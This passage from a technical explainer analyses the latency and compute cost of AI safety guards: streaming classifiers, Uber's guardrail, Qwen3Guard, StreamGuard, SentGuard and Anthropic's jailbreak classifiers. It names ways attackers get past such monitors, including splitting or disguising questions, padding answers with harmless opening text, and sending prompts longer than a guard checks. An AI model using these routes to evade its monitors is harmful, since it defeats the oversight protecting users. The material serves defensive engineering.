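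OpenAI uses a similar model, Safety Reasoner, internally. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, an overhead of up to 19% on the remaining compute.

### Reasoning without writing it down

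Several recent guards are designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without decoding it as text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds an internal vector back into itself at each step instead of generating a word. CoLaGuard, the guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), takes a fixed number of these steps, six in Liu and colleagues' comparison. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) replaces the repeated steps with a single pass over the input and 32 trained placeholder tokens appended to it. Some of these tokens are for the safe reading, some for the unsafe one, and some for comparing the two.

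REALGUARD controls how many latent reasoning steps it takes. The 8B version averages 1.6 steps, compared with GuardReasoner's 269 tokens of reasoning, and is fourteen times as fast with a slightly higher F1. Liu and colleagues started from GuardReasoner's trained parameters, so perhaps the written explanations had already provided most of their benefit during training, which would explain why so few steps are enough.

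An operator may still need a readable reason for a verdict, for instance when a user appeals a block. REALGUARD has a separate 1B model that writes an explanation on request in about 245 milliseconds. Another language model judged up to 88% of these explanations acceptable in tests. Because the 1B model writes the explanation after the guard has decided, even a plausible explanation may not describe how the guard reached its verdict.

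### Verdict first, explanation later

A guard can also avoid the delay by writing its label before its explanation. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard from the company FutureAGI that works this way. The system acts as soon as the label is complete, while the guard finishes the explanation in the background for a log. For text, the median time was 65 milliseconds to the label and 653 to the explanation. At P99, the times were 77 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds. Labels for images and audio clips took a median of about 105 milliseconds, although one audio clip in a hundred took over 380.

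An explanation written after the label cannot change it, so putting the label first gives up any benefit of reasoning beforehand. The company's tests suggest that this loses little. Its researchers trained versions of the guard that gave only a label, reasoned first, explained afterwards, or did both. On text, the version that reasoned first was not the best in any of the four categories tested. For sexist content, its F1 on violations was 89.9, compared with 92.7 for the label-only version and 95.0 for the version that explained afterwards. After reading some of the outputs, the researchers suspected that the reasoning versions sometimes overanalyzed a case and reached a worse verdict as a result.

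The same paper reports timings for three open guards on 1,024 texts. Each ran on one H100 with the serving software vLLM, and generation stopped after two tokens. The table also gives each guard's F1 score on violations in two of the categories.

| Guard | Median | P90 | P99 | Slowest | F1, toxicity | F1, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 21.6 ms | 39.0 ms | 51.4 ms | 109.6 ms | 68.7 | 87.0 |
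| Protect | 26.4 ms | 48.7 ms | 70.3 ms | 89.5 ms | 82.7 | 96.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 28.3 ms | 45.1 ms | 61.0 ms | 137.7 ms | 37.6 | 76.2 |

Protect is the slowest of the three at P90 and P99. Avinash and colleagues stress that it has the lowest maximum, but the maximum is a single request out of 1,024. Protect's output also begins with a tag that introduces the label, so the two-token measurement probably ends before the verdict and understates the delay. The 65 milliseconds measured up to the closing tag better reflects how long a user waits.

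Protect also uses a separate, small set of add-on parameters for each of its four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. Checking a text for all four therefore takes four passes, which could run in parallel but would still use four times the computation of a single pass. Llama Guard 4 checks for all of its hazards in one pass.

The detection scores also need careful reading. FutureAGI assembled the test set itself, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 21% of the original text labels after the researchers audited samples of its proposals. Protect was trained on data labelled the same way, while Llama Guard 4 follows a different list of hazards. Protect's 45-point lead on toxicity probably shows that Llama Guard 4 fits FutureAGI's definition poorly, but a lead of two or three points would mean little when a fifth of the labels were open to dispute.

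### Why timings of the same guard disagree

*GuardReasoner* reports an inference time of 35.8 milliseconds per query for its 8B model on an H100. Liu and colleagues measured 792 milliseconds for the same model, 22 times as long. A single user's wait would probably differ from both figures.

The model writes about 260 tokens per query, so 35.8 milliseconds per query is 0.14 milliseconds per token. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so one pass over an 8B model's 16 GB takes nearly 5 milliseconds. The researchers must have processed at least 35 queries at a time and divided the total time by the number of queries. The result is a fair measure of the GPU time each query uses, but a user whose query ran alone would wait at least 1.25 seconds.

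Liu and colleagues' figure probably has a milder form of the same problem. 2.8 milliseconds per token is still faster than an H100's memory allows for one query, which suggests that they divided the time for each batch of eight by eight. If so, every text in the batch waited about 6.3 seconds for GuardReasoner and 0.23 seconds for Llama Guard 3. The ranking of the guards still holds, but the millisecond figures can't be added to a protected model's TTFT.

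These differences matter when a paper copies timings from elsewhere. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) timed their own small classifiers at 8 to 15 milliseconds, one prompt at a time. They compared these timings with GuardReasoner's published 27 to 36 milliseconds and another paper's 59 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3-1B, and called the comparison fair because everyone had used an H100. Taken literally, these figures mean that a 1B model giving a short verdict is slower than an 8B model writing 260 tokens. Islam and Surdeanu probably understated their classifiers' advantage over GuardReasoner, which for a single request must be far greater than the factor of three they claim.

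Older hardware and software widen the spread further. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) measured 141 milliseconds per sample for Llama Guard 2 on an NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017, and 950 milliseconds for Granite Guardian 3.0 on the same GPU. The two models use almost the same amount of memory, so most of the difference must come from output length or the software running the model.

### A guard in production at Uber

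Uber built *Persona Guardrail* for customer-service and booking agents. The guard blocks attacks, as well as harmless requests outside the agents' narrow purpose. It checks the user's message before the agent starts and the agent's response before the user sees it. Neither check runs while the agent is working, so the user waits for both. Uber therefore set a target of less than 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile for each guard call.

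The guard is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, stored at one byte each. It generates a single token, allow or block. Uber ran it on one accelerator with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and raised the load from 5 to 50 requests per second:

| Measure | Over the tested range | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 19.43 to 25.34 ms | – |
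| P90 | 57.30 to 61.08 ms | under 100 ms |
| P99 | 76.77 to 104.15 ms | – |

These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. An exchange with two checks would typically take at least 40 to 50 milliseconds longer. The user also loses streaming, because the second check can't start until the response is finished.

Most of the speed comes from prefix caching, which stores the key-value cache for the shared preamble of instructions and policy and reuses it across requests. Each new request then needs prefill for only about a fourteenth of the guard's input. A router sends each request to a machine that already has the right preamble cached. This design, which also scales the routing machines and the accelerators separately, cut guard-call latency by about 30% compared with Uber's earlier general-purpose serving system.

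Caching also lets a guard use a detailed policy with little extra computation, because the server rarely has to reprocess the longer preamble. In Uber's benchmark, a guard given only a general description of the agent approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A refined list of permitted requests reduced that to 4.7%, while the share of harmless messages blocked stayed at about 3.6%. Adding a list of forbidden requests as well reduced wrong approvals to 2.0% but raised the share of harmless messages blocked to 8.2%.

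The saving from caching depends on the order of the template, because a server can reuse a cache only up to the first token that differs. The policy has to come before the user's text for its cache to be reused, and a timestamp or user name at the top would prevent that. Llama Guard's template names the role to be judged, user or agent, near the beginning. When the guard checks an answer, it therefore cannot reuse its computation on the conversation from the prompt check, even though most of the text is the same.

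The latency target also affected which model Uber could use. In the selection tests, a larger-capacity alternative, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved 7% of a set of generic attacks, with a median latency of 150 milliseconds. The model Uber chose approved 15% but took only 95 milliseconds. Two smaller models blocked more harmless requests than the chosen model, which blocked at most 1%. Qwen3-8B blocked 7% to 15% of them and was also slower, at 170 milliseconds, because all its parameters are active for every token. Qwen2.5-3B was the fastest, at 81 milliseconds, but blocked a third to a half of them.

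The chosen model's median latency was 95 milliseconds in those tests and about 20 in the load test. The 30% saving explains only a small part of that drop, so the two tests must have differed in other ways. If the rejected model would have sped up as much, it could also have met the target, and Uber might have halved the number of attacks that got through.

Uber reports false positives below 1% and wrong approvals below 2% in production. The researchers also had several frontier models attack the guard over multiple turns. Even when the attacker had the exact list of permitted requests, the guard blocked over 85% of the attacks from the most capable model.

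### Load, prompt length and cold starts

Uber's P99 latency passed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests per second, while the median barely moved and the accelerator was less than 65% busy. A benchmark that sends one request at a time would not have shown this increase, and it would have underestimated the accelerator's capacity. At 25 milliseconds per call, a server handling one request at a time could process 40 per second, but Uber's accelerator handled 50 by overlapping them.

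That throughput allows a rough estimate of cost. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour and constantly runs 50 checks per second, each check costs 0.0017 cents, and two checks per exchange cost 0.0033 cents. At a tenth of that load, each check costs ten times as much. Running the guard on the protected model's GPU avoids paying for an idle chip, but *PGuard* found that a second large guard could raise serving costs to 2.7 times the baseline when the GPU was already full.

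Uber's prompts are also short, with 86% of them under 1,000 tokens. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half that rate, an 8B guard would take about 16 milliseconds to prefill 500 tokens and 150 milliseconds to prefill 4,096. It would take just over a second for 20,000 tokens, which is close to the average prompt in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic, and attention would account for two-fifths of that time. Safety benchmarks consist mostly of short prompts, so their timings are weak evidence of how long a guard would take on long documents or coding sessions.

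Uber's system rejects the 2.1% of guard prompts that exceed 4,096 tokens before they reach the accelerator. This keeps long prompts from slowing other requests, but an operator who copies it has to decide what happens to the requests the guard didn't check. Blocking them turns away more users than the guard's false positives do, while letting them through allows attackers to evade the guard by writing longer messages.

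A cold start can add more latency than any of this. When an operator adds a machine to handle a surge, or restarts a guard that was shut down to save money, the machine must load the model's parameters before it can answer. If storage delivers 2 GB per second, loading Llama Guard 4's 24 GB takes 12 seconds, about 400 times its median latency in FutureAGI's test. The serving software also takes time to start, and the first request for each policy has to process the whole preamble because the cache is empty. Benchmarks normally start timing after all this is done. An operator whose traffic arrives in bursts can keep a spare copy of the guard loaded, but then pays for a GPU that is idle most of the day.

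## What does it cost to check an answer while it is being streamed?

A guard that checks an answer while the protected model writes it adds almost nothing to the total response time, provided each check finishes before the next piece of text is ready. If it keeps its key-value cache, it also does no more arithmetic than a guard that processes the prompt and finished answer once. However, it uses more GPU time, holds memory for longer and must classify text before the answer is complete. The Qwen3Guard family includes both kinds of guard, and the streaming version scores about three F1 points lower on answers.

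### How often to check

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which presents a streaming monitor, calls checking a completed answer "full detection" and checking an unfinished one "partial detection". For partial detection, the operator has to choose whether to check after every token, after a fixed number of tokens, or at the end of each sentence or clause.

The table compares four schedules for checking a 500-token answer that starts after 1 second and continues at 50 milliseconds per token. Each check takes 36 milliseconds and runs while the model keeps writing. The system either holds text until it passes a check, or shows text immediately and stops the answer if the text fails a check.

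| Check after | Guard calls | First text appears, if held | Unchecked text the user can see, if not held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 500 | 1.04 s | 1 token |
| Every 10 tokens, about a clause | 50 | 1.49 s | up to 10 tokens |
| Every 50 tokens | 10 | 3.49 s | up to 50 tokens |
| The whole answer | 1 | 26 s | all 500 tokens |

Most of the delay comes from waiting for a block to fill. With 50-token blocks, the first text appears 2.49 seconds late, and the check accounts for only 0.04 seconds of that. Shortening the block would therefore reduce the delay much more than speeding up the guard. Text also arrives in bursts, one every 2.5 seconds, which makes a chat message awkward to read. The last token appears after 26 seconds on all four schedules, so a benchmark that reports only total response time would show no difference between them.

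Checking in fixed blocks is simple to implement, but a block can end in the middle of a phrase. Checking at the end of each sentence lets the guard classify a complete statement, but the wait then depends on how the protected model punctuates.

### Reading the same text again

To judge the newest words, an exchange classifier needs the prompt and everything the model has written so far. With a 1,500-token prompt and a check every 50 tokens, a guard that starts afresh each time processes 1,550 tokens at the first check, 1,600 at the second and 2,000 at the tenth. The total is 17,750. For a prompt of p tokens, an answer of a tokens and blocks of b tokens, it is

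(a/b)·p + a²/(2b) + a/2.

The first term counts the prompt tokens, which the guard reprocesses at every check. They account for 15,000 of the 17,750 tokens here. A guard that keeps its cache between checks processes each token only once, for a total of 2,000, regardless of the check schedule.

| Check after | Tokens without a cache | Overhead, 8B guard on a 100B model | Tokens with a cache | Overhead |
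|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 875,250 | 3,501% | 2,000 | 8% |
| Every 10 tokens | 87,750 | 351% | 2,000 | 8% |
| Every 50 tokens | 17,750 | 71% | 2,000 | 8% |
| The whole answer | 2,000 | 8% | 2,000 | 8% |

Long prompts increase the overhead of re-reading. Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged about 19,300 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. At those lengths, checking every 50 answer tokens without a cache would process about twelve times as many tokens as checking once at the end. Leaving out the prompt would cut the 17,750 tokens in the example to 2,750, but the guard would then miss answers that look harmful only alongside the question, such as those that call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

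A guard that writes its verdict as text can also use a cache. The template in *SentGuard* puts the instructions first, then the user's query and the answer so far, so a server with prefix caching only has to process the newest words and a closing line, then generate the verdict.

### A score for every token

Token-by-token guards don't write a verdict at all. At each token, a language model computes a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in the context of everything before it. An ordinary model uses the final layer's vector to choose the next token. A streaming guard passes it to a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the vector into a safety score. In *Predict, Don't React*, which introduces the guard StreamGuard, the score is

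risk = σ(W·h + b),

where h is the vector, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a model with a width of 4,096, the head adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the billions the model already performs.

Each cached key and value depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so it remains valid as the answer grows. When the protected model produces a token, the guard runs only that token through its layers, looks up the earlier keys and values in the cache and outputs a new score.

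The 8% overhead counts only arithmetic, so it doesn't show how the schedules differ in memory reads. A guard that scores each token as it arrives has to read all its parameters from memory 500 times for a 500-token answer, just as the protected model does during decode. A guard that waits for blocks of 50 tokens does the same arithmetic but reads its parameters only ten times. Batching many users' answers lets them share each read, but the token-by-token guard still has to read its parameters more often.

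List prices give a rough estimate of the cost of the check. If Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the guard for Claude Opus 4.6 and read all 2,000 tokens at the input price, the check would cost 0.2 cents, or 10% of the cost of the exchange. If the provider instead charged the output price for the 500 answer tokens, because they pass through the guard one at a time, the check would cost 0.4 cents, or 20%.

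The guard also has to keep its cache in memory until the answer ends. With the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a cache for 2,000 tokens takes about 0.26 GB. A single check at the end needs that memory for a fraction of a second, while a streaming check needs it for most of the 26 seconds. A hundred answers in progress could require up to 26 GB, about a third of an 80 GB H100, in addition to the guard's 16 GB of parameters.

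### What Qwen3Guard loses by judging early

The Qwen team trained two kinds of guard from the same base models. Qwen3Guard-Gen takes a finished text and generates a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream has two lightweight classification heads attached to its final layer and labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode, an operator treats "controversial" as unsafe.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the loss in detection as modest. The table shows average F1 in strict mode on the same six sets of answers.

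| Size | Qwen3Guard-Gen, finished answer | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| 4B | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| 8B | 83.6 | 80.4 |

The smallest guard that checks only the finished answer scores higher than the largest streaming guard. An operator who doesn't need to stream could therefore get slightly better detection with less than a tenth of the parameters.

The streaming guard scores lower than the generative one only on answers, where it has less text to go on and cannot reverse an early mistake. On prompts, which both versions read in full, the 8B streaming guard averages 86.7 and the generative one 86.2, so the classification heads are probably not the cause of the gap.

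Qwen3Guard-Stream is also awkward to serve. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard stream*, the heads come as custom code that runs only in Hugging Face's transformers library before version 5. İSKİ AI Team's *Qwen3Guard Stream 4B bnb fp4*, the page for a community version with compressed parameters, adds that the serving software vLLM does not support the model. An operator who wants to batch many users' answers efficiently may therefore have to write some of the serving code. The İSKİ page gives a latency of about 30 milliseconds for one classification pass, but this is a single figure from an unofficial source and may not reflect the time for each new token.

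### Forecasting where an answer is going

Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to find the first token at which an answer has become unsafe, so by design it should not flag an answer before harmful text appears. StreamGuard, from the company SB Intuitions, instead estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. If an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must", a guard like Qwen3Guard-Stream may still label it safe, while StreamGuard should already give it a high harm score.

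To create the training targets, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of every unfinished answer. An existing guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored all 16 completed texts, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. This way, people don't have to mark the exact token where an answer turns harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* used a more laborious method, building a set of 29,000 prompt-answer pairs with labels on individual tokens. Generating StreamGuard's continuations takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once, for training, and it adds no compute or latency to a check.

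The main timing test used 813 unsafe answers from Qwen's own test set. Annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence in each answer, and a flag counted as on time if it came before the end of that sentence. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
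| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, Gemma 3 1B | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard, Gemma 3 0.3B | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe answers without flagging more harmless ones. The 8B version's average F1 on answers is 81.9, which is 1.5 points above Qwen3Guard-Stream's but below the 83.6 of the guard that waits for the full answer. The 1B version comes close to the 8B one on every measure, with an average F1 of 81.3, so the larger model's extra compute improves accuracy little here. False positives more than double with the 0.3B version.

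Catching more harmful answers early involves a tradeoff even when the guard's size stays the same. When the researchers trained the 8B guard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of their average, it caught 95.1% of harmful answers on time and missed 3.8%. But it flagged 6.8% of the harmless answers, and its average F1 fell to 79.0.

The on-time figures are probably optimistic for jailbreaks. In 91% of the test answers, the first sentence was already unsafe. An attacker can ask the model to begin with several harmless paragraphs, so the guard has to stay accurate over a much longer text. For ordinary harmful requests, though, the same result suggests that an operator could check the start of an answer closely and the rest less often.

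### Keeping up with the protected model

The researchers timed StreamGuard on an H100 that handled one answer at a time. They started from a 1,024-token text and averaged over the next 1,024 tokens. They compared each guard's decision time with the time per output token (TPOT) of two protected models, which was 9.8 milliseconds for Llama 3 8B and 99.2 milliseconds for Llama 3 70B.

| StreamGuard version | Time per decision | Ratio to Llama 3 8B | Ratio to Llama 3 70B |
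|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.7 ms | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 0.10 |

All the ratios are below one, so on average every guard finishes its check before the protected model produces its next token. But an 8B guard on an 8B model has an average margin of only 0.3 milliseconds, so a slight slowdown on a busy server would make it fall behind.

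Each model had its hardware to itself, so the times also measure how much GPU time the check uses. The 8B guard uses 97% as much GPU time as the 8B model it protects, which almost doubles the GPU time needed for decoding. The 70B model ran on two GPUs, so the same guard adds about 5% to its GPU time.

That 5% is low because the 70B model ran slowly. Two H100s working in parallel could read its 140 GB of parameters in about 21 milliseconds, and one H100 could read the guard's 16 GB in about 5. If both models ran near those limits, the check would add about 11% to GPU time, in line with their parameter counts. The guard would still need only about a quarter as long per token as the 70B model, so it would easily keep up.

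### Two flags in a row

A token-by-token guard has 500 chances to raise a false alarm on a 500-token answer. If it wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt 39% of harmless answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore has the system act only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. *Predict, Don't React* uses the same rule in its tests of answers. With this rule, and still assuming independent errors, the guard in the example would interrupt about 0.05% of harmless answers.

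The real benefit must be much smaller, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context and a guard that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. *Predict, Don't React* varies how the guard is trained but not this rule, so its experiments don't measure how many false positives the rule prevents.

The rule delays a stop by one check, which is one token, or 50 milliseconds in the running example, for a guard that checks every token. If the system holds text back, harmless tokens go out as usual and only a flagged token has to wait for the next one. With blocks of 50 tokens, the delay would be 2.5 seconds, and the user could see another 50 tokens.

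Anthropic's 2025 output classifier permanently stops an answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. Sharma and colleagues addressed false alarms during training. They started by training the classifier on its score at each token separately and, over the first three-quarters of training, gradually shifted to the highest score so far, which matches how the classifier works in use. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable because only one token position at a time contributes to learning.

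### Checking one clause at a time

SentGuard, a 4B guard from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, buffers each chunk of text until it has checked it, while the protected model writes the next one. The paper calls these chunks sentences, but the software also cuts at commas, and the average chunk is about 10 tokens long. The software makes no exception for decimal points, web addresses or program code, so it would split "3.14" in two. A long stretch of code without punctuation would leave the user waiting.

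The researchers tested several guards by showing them answers one chunk at a time. The table gives average results across the four test sets that the researchers did not build. A safe answer counts as wrongly flagged if the guard flags it at any point.

| Guard | Caught within 2 chunks | Caught within 6 chunks | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 90.7% | 96.8% | 8.1% |
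| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 84.3% | 91.9% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 77.8% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.0% | 79.6% | 7.7% |

With the researchers' own test set included, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks and flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. Guards designed for finished text did poorly on that test set, which also contains the protected model's reasoning. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 45% of its harmless answers at some point and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%, so an operator cannot check streamed answers simply by running an ordinary guard more often.

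When the researchers trained SentGuard only on complete answers, it caught 61% of the unsafe answers in the WildGuardTest test set within two chunks. Adding unfinished answers to the training data raised that to 89%.

Qwen3Guard-Stream looks much worse in SentGuard's tests than in StreamGuard's, catching only 53% within two chunks on WildGuardTest. Much of the disagreement arises because StreamGuard counted from the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe, while SentGuard counted from the start of the answer. SentGuard's method penalises a guard for waiting until the harm is explicit, as Qwen3Guard-Stream is designed to do. After two chunks, or about 20 tokens, many answers contain little of substance, so SentGuard is probably reacting partly to the question and to signs that the model is about to comply.

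The false-positive rates are too high for a public chatbot, but the test sets consist largely of sensitive topics, so ordinary traffic should trigger fewer flags.

### 36 milliseconds or 576

SentGuard estimated latency by replaying 160-token answers in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Making the protected model wait for every check added 576 milliseconds to the answer. With the buffer, checking added only 36 milliseconds at any speed from 20 to 160 tokens per second, the same as a single check at the end. At 320 tokens per second, the model finished some chunks before the guard was ready, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

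This was a simulation with a fixed time per check and average chunk lengths. On a real server, some checks would be slow and some chunks short, so a two-token chunk such as "However," would be ready before the guard had finished checking the previous one. The figures also leave out the wait for the first chunk to fill. In the example with 50 milliseconds per token, that wait adds almost half a second before the user sees anything.

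The 36 milliseconds probably cover only the verdict. SentGuard generates "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" first, then a structured explanation, with a limit of 64 tokens for both. An A800, the type of GPU used to train it, takes about 4 milliseconds to read a 4B model's parameters, which it must do for each token, so 36 milliseconds is enough for at most nine tokens. Generating all 64 would take about a quarter of a second. That would still fit within the half-second that a 10-token chunk takes at ordinary chat speeds, but it would use seven times as much GPU time.

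SentGuard's developers criticise token-by-token guards for running too often. Counting calls exaggerates the difference in compute, because each token-by-token call does much less work. For a 160-token answer, SentGuard's 16 calls take 576 milliseconds of GPU time, while the 3B version of StreamGuard would need 160 calls and 960 milliseconds. The measurements come from different setups, so the gap could be larger or smaller. Both guards use far more GPU time than a single check at the end, which takes 36 milliseconds, even when the user notices no delay.

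Stopping an unsafe answer early saves the compute the protected model would have used to generate the rest. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard stopped unsafe answers after 4.7% of their length on average and saved 451 tokens each. On BeaverTails, it needed 27% of the answer and saved 64 tokens. The saving is small in normal use. If one answer in a thousand is unsafe, saving 451 tokens on it averages less than half a token per answer, too little to offset the compute used by the extra checks.

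### Hold the text back, or stop it later?

If a classifier flags text after a website has streamed it, the site can clear the text from the screen, but it cannot recall text that someone has copied or that a program received directly.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether their output classifier stopped answers soon enough. They took 10,000 complete answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the guarded system blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the output classifier blocked, they kept only the text up to the token that first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge it. In 117 cases, the user would already have received harmful information.

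The researchers report the 117 late stops as 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. This is correct, but the denominator is all 10,000 attempts, including some that the input classifier blocked before any answer could reach the user. The share of late stops among the answers that the output classifier stopped must be higher. If it stopped 2,000 answers, the share would be 5.9%. The late stops are in addition to the 330 attempts that the system did not block at all.

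Holding text back would prevent only some of these failures. A buffer hides the newest chunk, but not the earlier chunks that the guard has already cleared. If an answer includes a dangerous detail in its third sentence and the guard doesn't detect it until the sixth, a one-sentence buffer doesn't help. A longer buffer would, but users would wait longer for the first text.

The test also assumed that the answer stops exactly where the classifier flags it. In Anthropic's bounty programme, a fault in the deployment let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. At 50 milliseconds per token, that is more than six seconds of text, or about thirteen of SentGuard's chunks. The classifier had already flagged the harmful text, so testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault. Sharma and colleagues recommend tests that attack the whole deployment as well as the classifier.

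Holding text back also offers some protection against faults of this kind. When a check's result is lost or late, a system that releases text only after the check clears it keeps the user waiting, while one that releases text until a check flags a problem lets the answer continue. With 10-token chunks, holding text back delays the start of each answer by about half a second.

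## How did Anthropic cut the compute overhead of its jailbreak classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%?

Anthropic made most of the saving by no longer running a separate language model on every exchange. In the system it described in January 2026, a probe reads Claude's internal activations, using almost no extra compute, and sends about one exchange in eighteen to a language-model classifier. Human attackers broke the new system less often than the old one, but they so rarely broke either one that the difference could be chance. All the figures come from Anthropic, which developed both the classifiers and the models they protect.

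### Where the 23.7% came from

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One classifier read the prompt and the other read the answer. The guarded system blocked over 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, while Sonnet alone blocked 14%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its February 2025 announcement that this increase was not statistically significant.

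As explained earlier, the 23.7% is an estimate from token prices and average Claude.ai token counts. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as on the Claude price list quoted earlier, the protected model's work on the average prompt and answer costs as much as

19,323 + 5 × 607 ≈ 22,359 input tokens.

The two classifiers together read 19,930 tokens and generate one. For that to add 23.7%, a Haiku input token must have cost about 27% as much as a Sonnet one:

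0.266 × 19,930 / 22,359 ≈ 23.7%.

With prompts this long and answers this short, the overhead is close to the price ratio between the two models. The input classifier accounts for 97% of the overhead. For the 1,500-token prompt and 500-token answer from earlier examples, the same classifiers would add about 13%.

The researchers compared their classifiers with three alternatives that were cheaper to build. All three prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier: one with only instructions, one with 32 examples as well, and one that had it reason before deciding. The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than all three and raised refusals the least. A classifier that uses as much compute per token as the model it protects adds about 89% overhead by the same calculation, or about 100% if it reasons first. The 32 examples add nothing to the estimate, which treats them as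 already cached. Training a small model instead of prompting a large one had therefore already cut the overhead by almost three-quarters, from about 89% to 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for a week. The company counted 339 serious participants, who held more than 300,000 chats. On the last two days, four of them got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly any question in the domain.

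### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues started from a version of this design and changed it in three steps. They measured each system's compute relative to the older design, which they set at 100. To test security, they paid people to attack each system and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities found. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack extracted answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

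| System | Model guarded in the attack tests | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.0187 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.0089 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.0088 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
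| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0051 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rates are based on very few successful attacks. If the last system had been as easy to break as the first, attackers would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. The three systems share an exchange classifier, so that change probably improved security, but the data can't show which of the three is safest.

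The tests differed in more than their classifiers. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. Those changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the lower rates. The protected model changed too, though the researchers argue this matters less because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

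### A safer classifier that cost 50% more

The older system was vulnerable to attacks that split up the question to hide it or disguised the answer. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get a poor answer. The researchers were still concerned, because the large gap between those two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce the model's abilities less.

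Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, again fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku. This needed no new kind of training, because the existing input classifier also worked well when given the answer along with the prompt. Seeing the answer helps because a question hidden in pieces is often easier to detect once the model starts putting the pieces together.

The vulnerability rate fell by about half with the exchange classifier. Before the change, attackers had found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Against the exchange classifier, they found one, after 100 hours.

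Compute rose by 50%. The researchers attribute the rise to moving the output check from a smaller model to one the size of Haiku. Token counts alone cannot explain an increase that large. Answers made up only 3% of the text in the 2025 sample, so reading them with Haiku would have added about 3% even if the old output classifier had used no compute.

The researchers must have counted compute differently from the 2025 price estimate. One likely reason is that checking a growing answer in small batches uses more GPU time per token than processing a long prompt in one pass. Another is that much of a typical prompt may already be cached, which would make the answer a larger share of the work. Either way, the table's relative figures are better for comparing the four systems than for calculating the exact overhead as a percentage of the protected model's compute.

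### What the two-stage cascade saved

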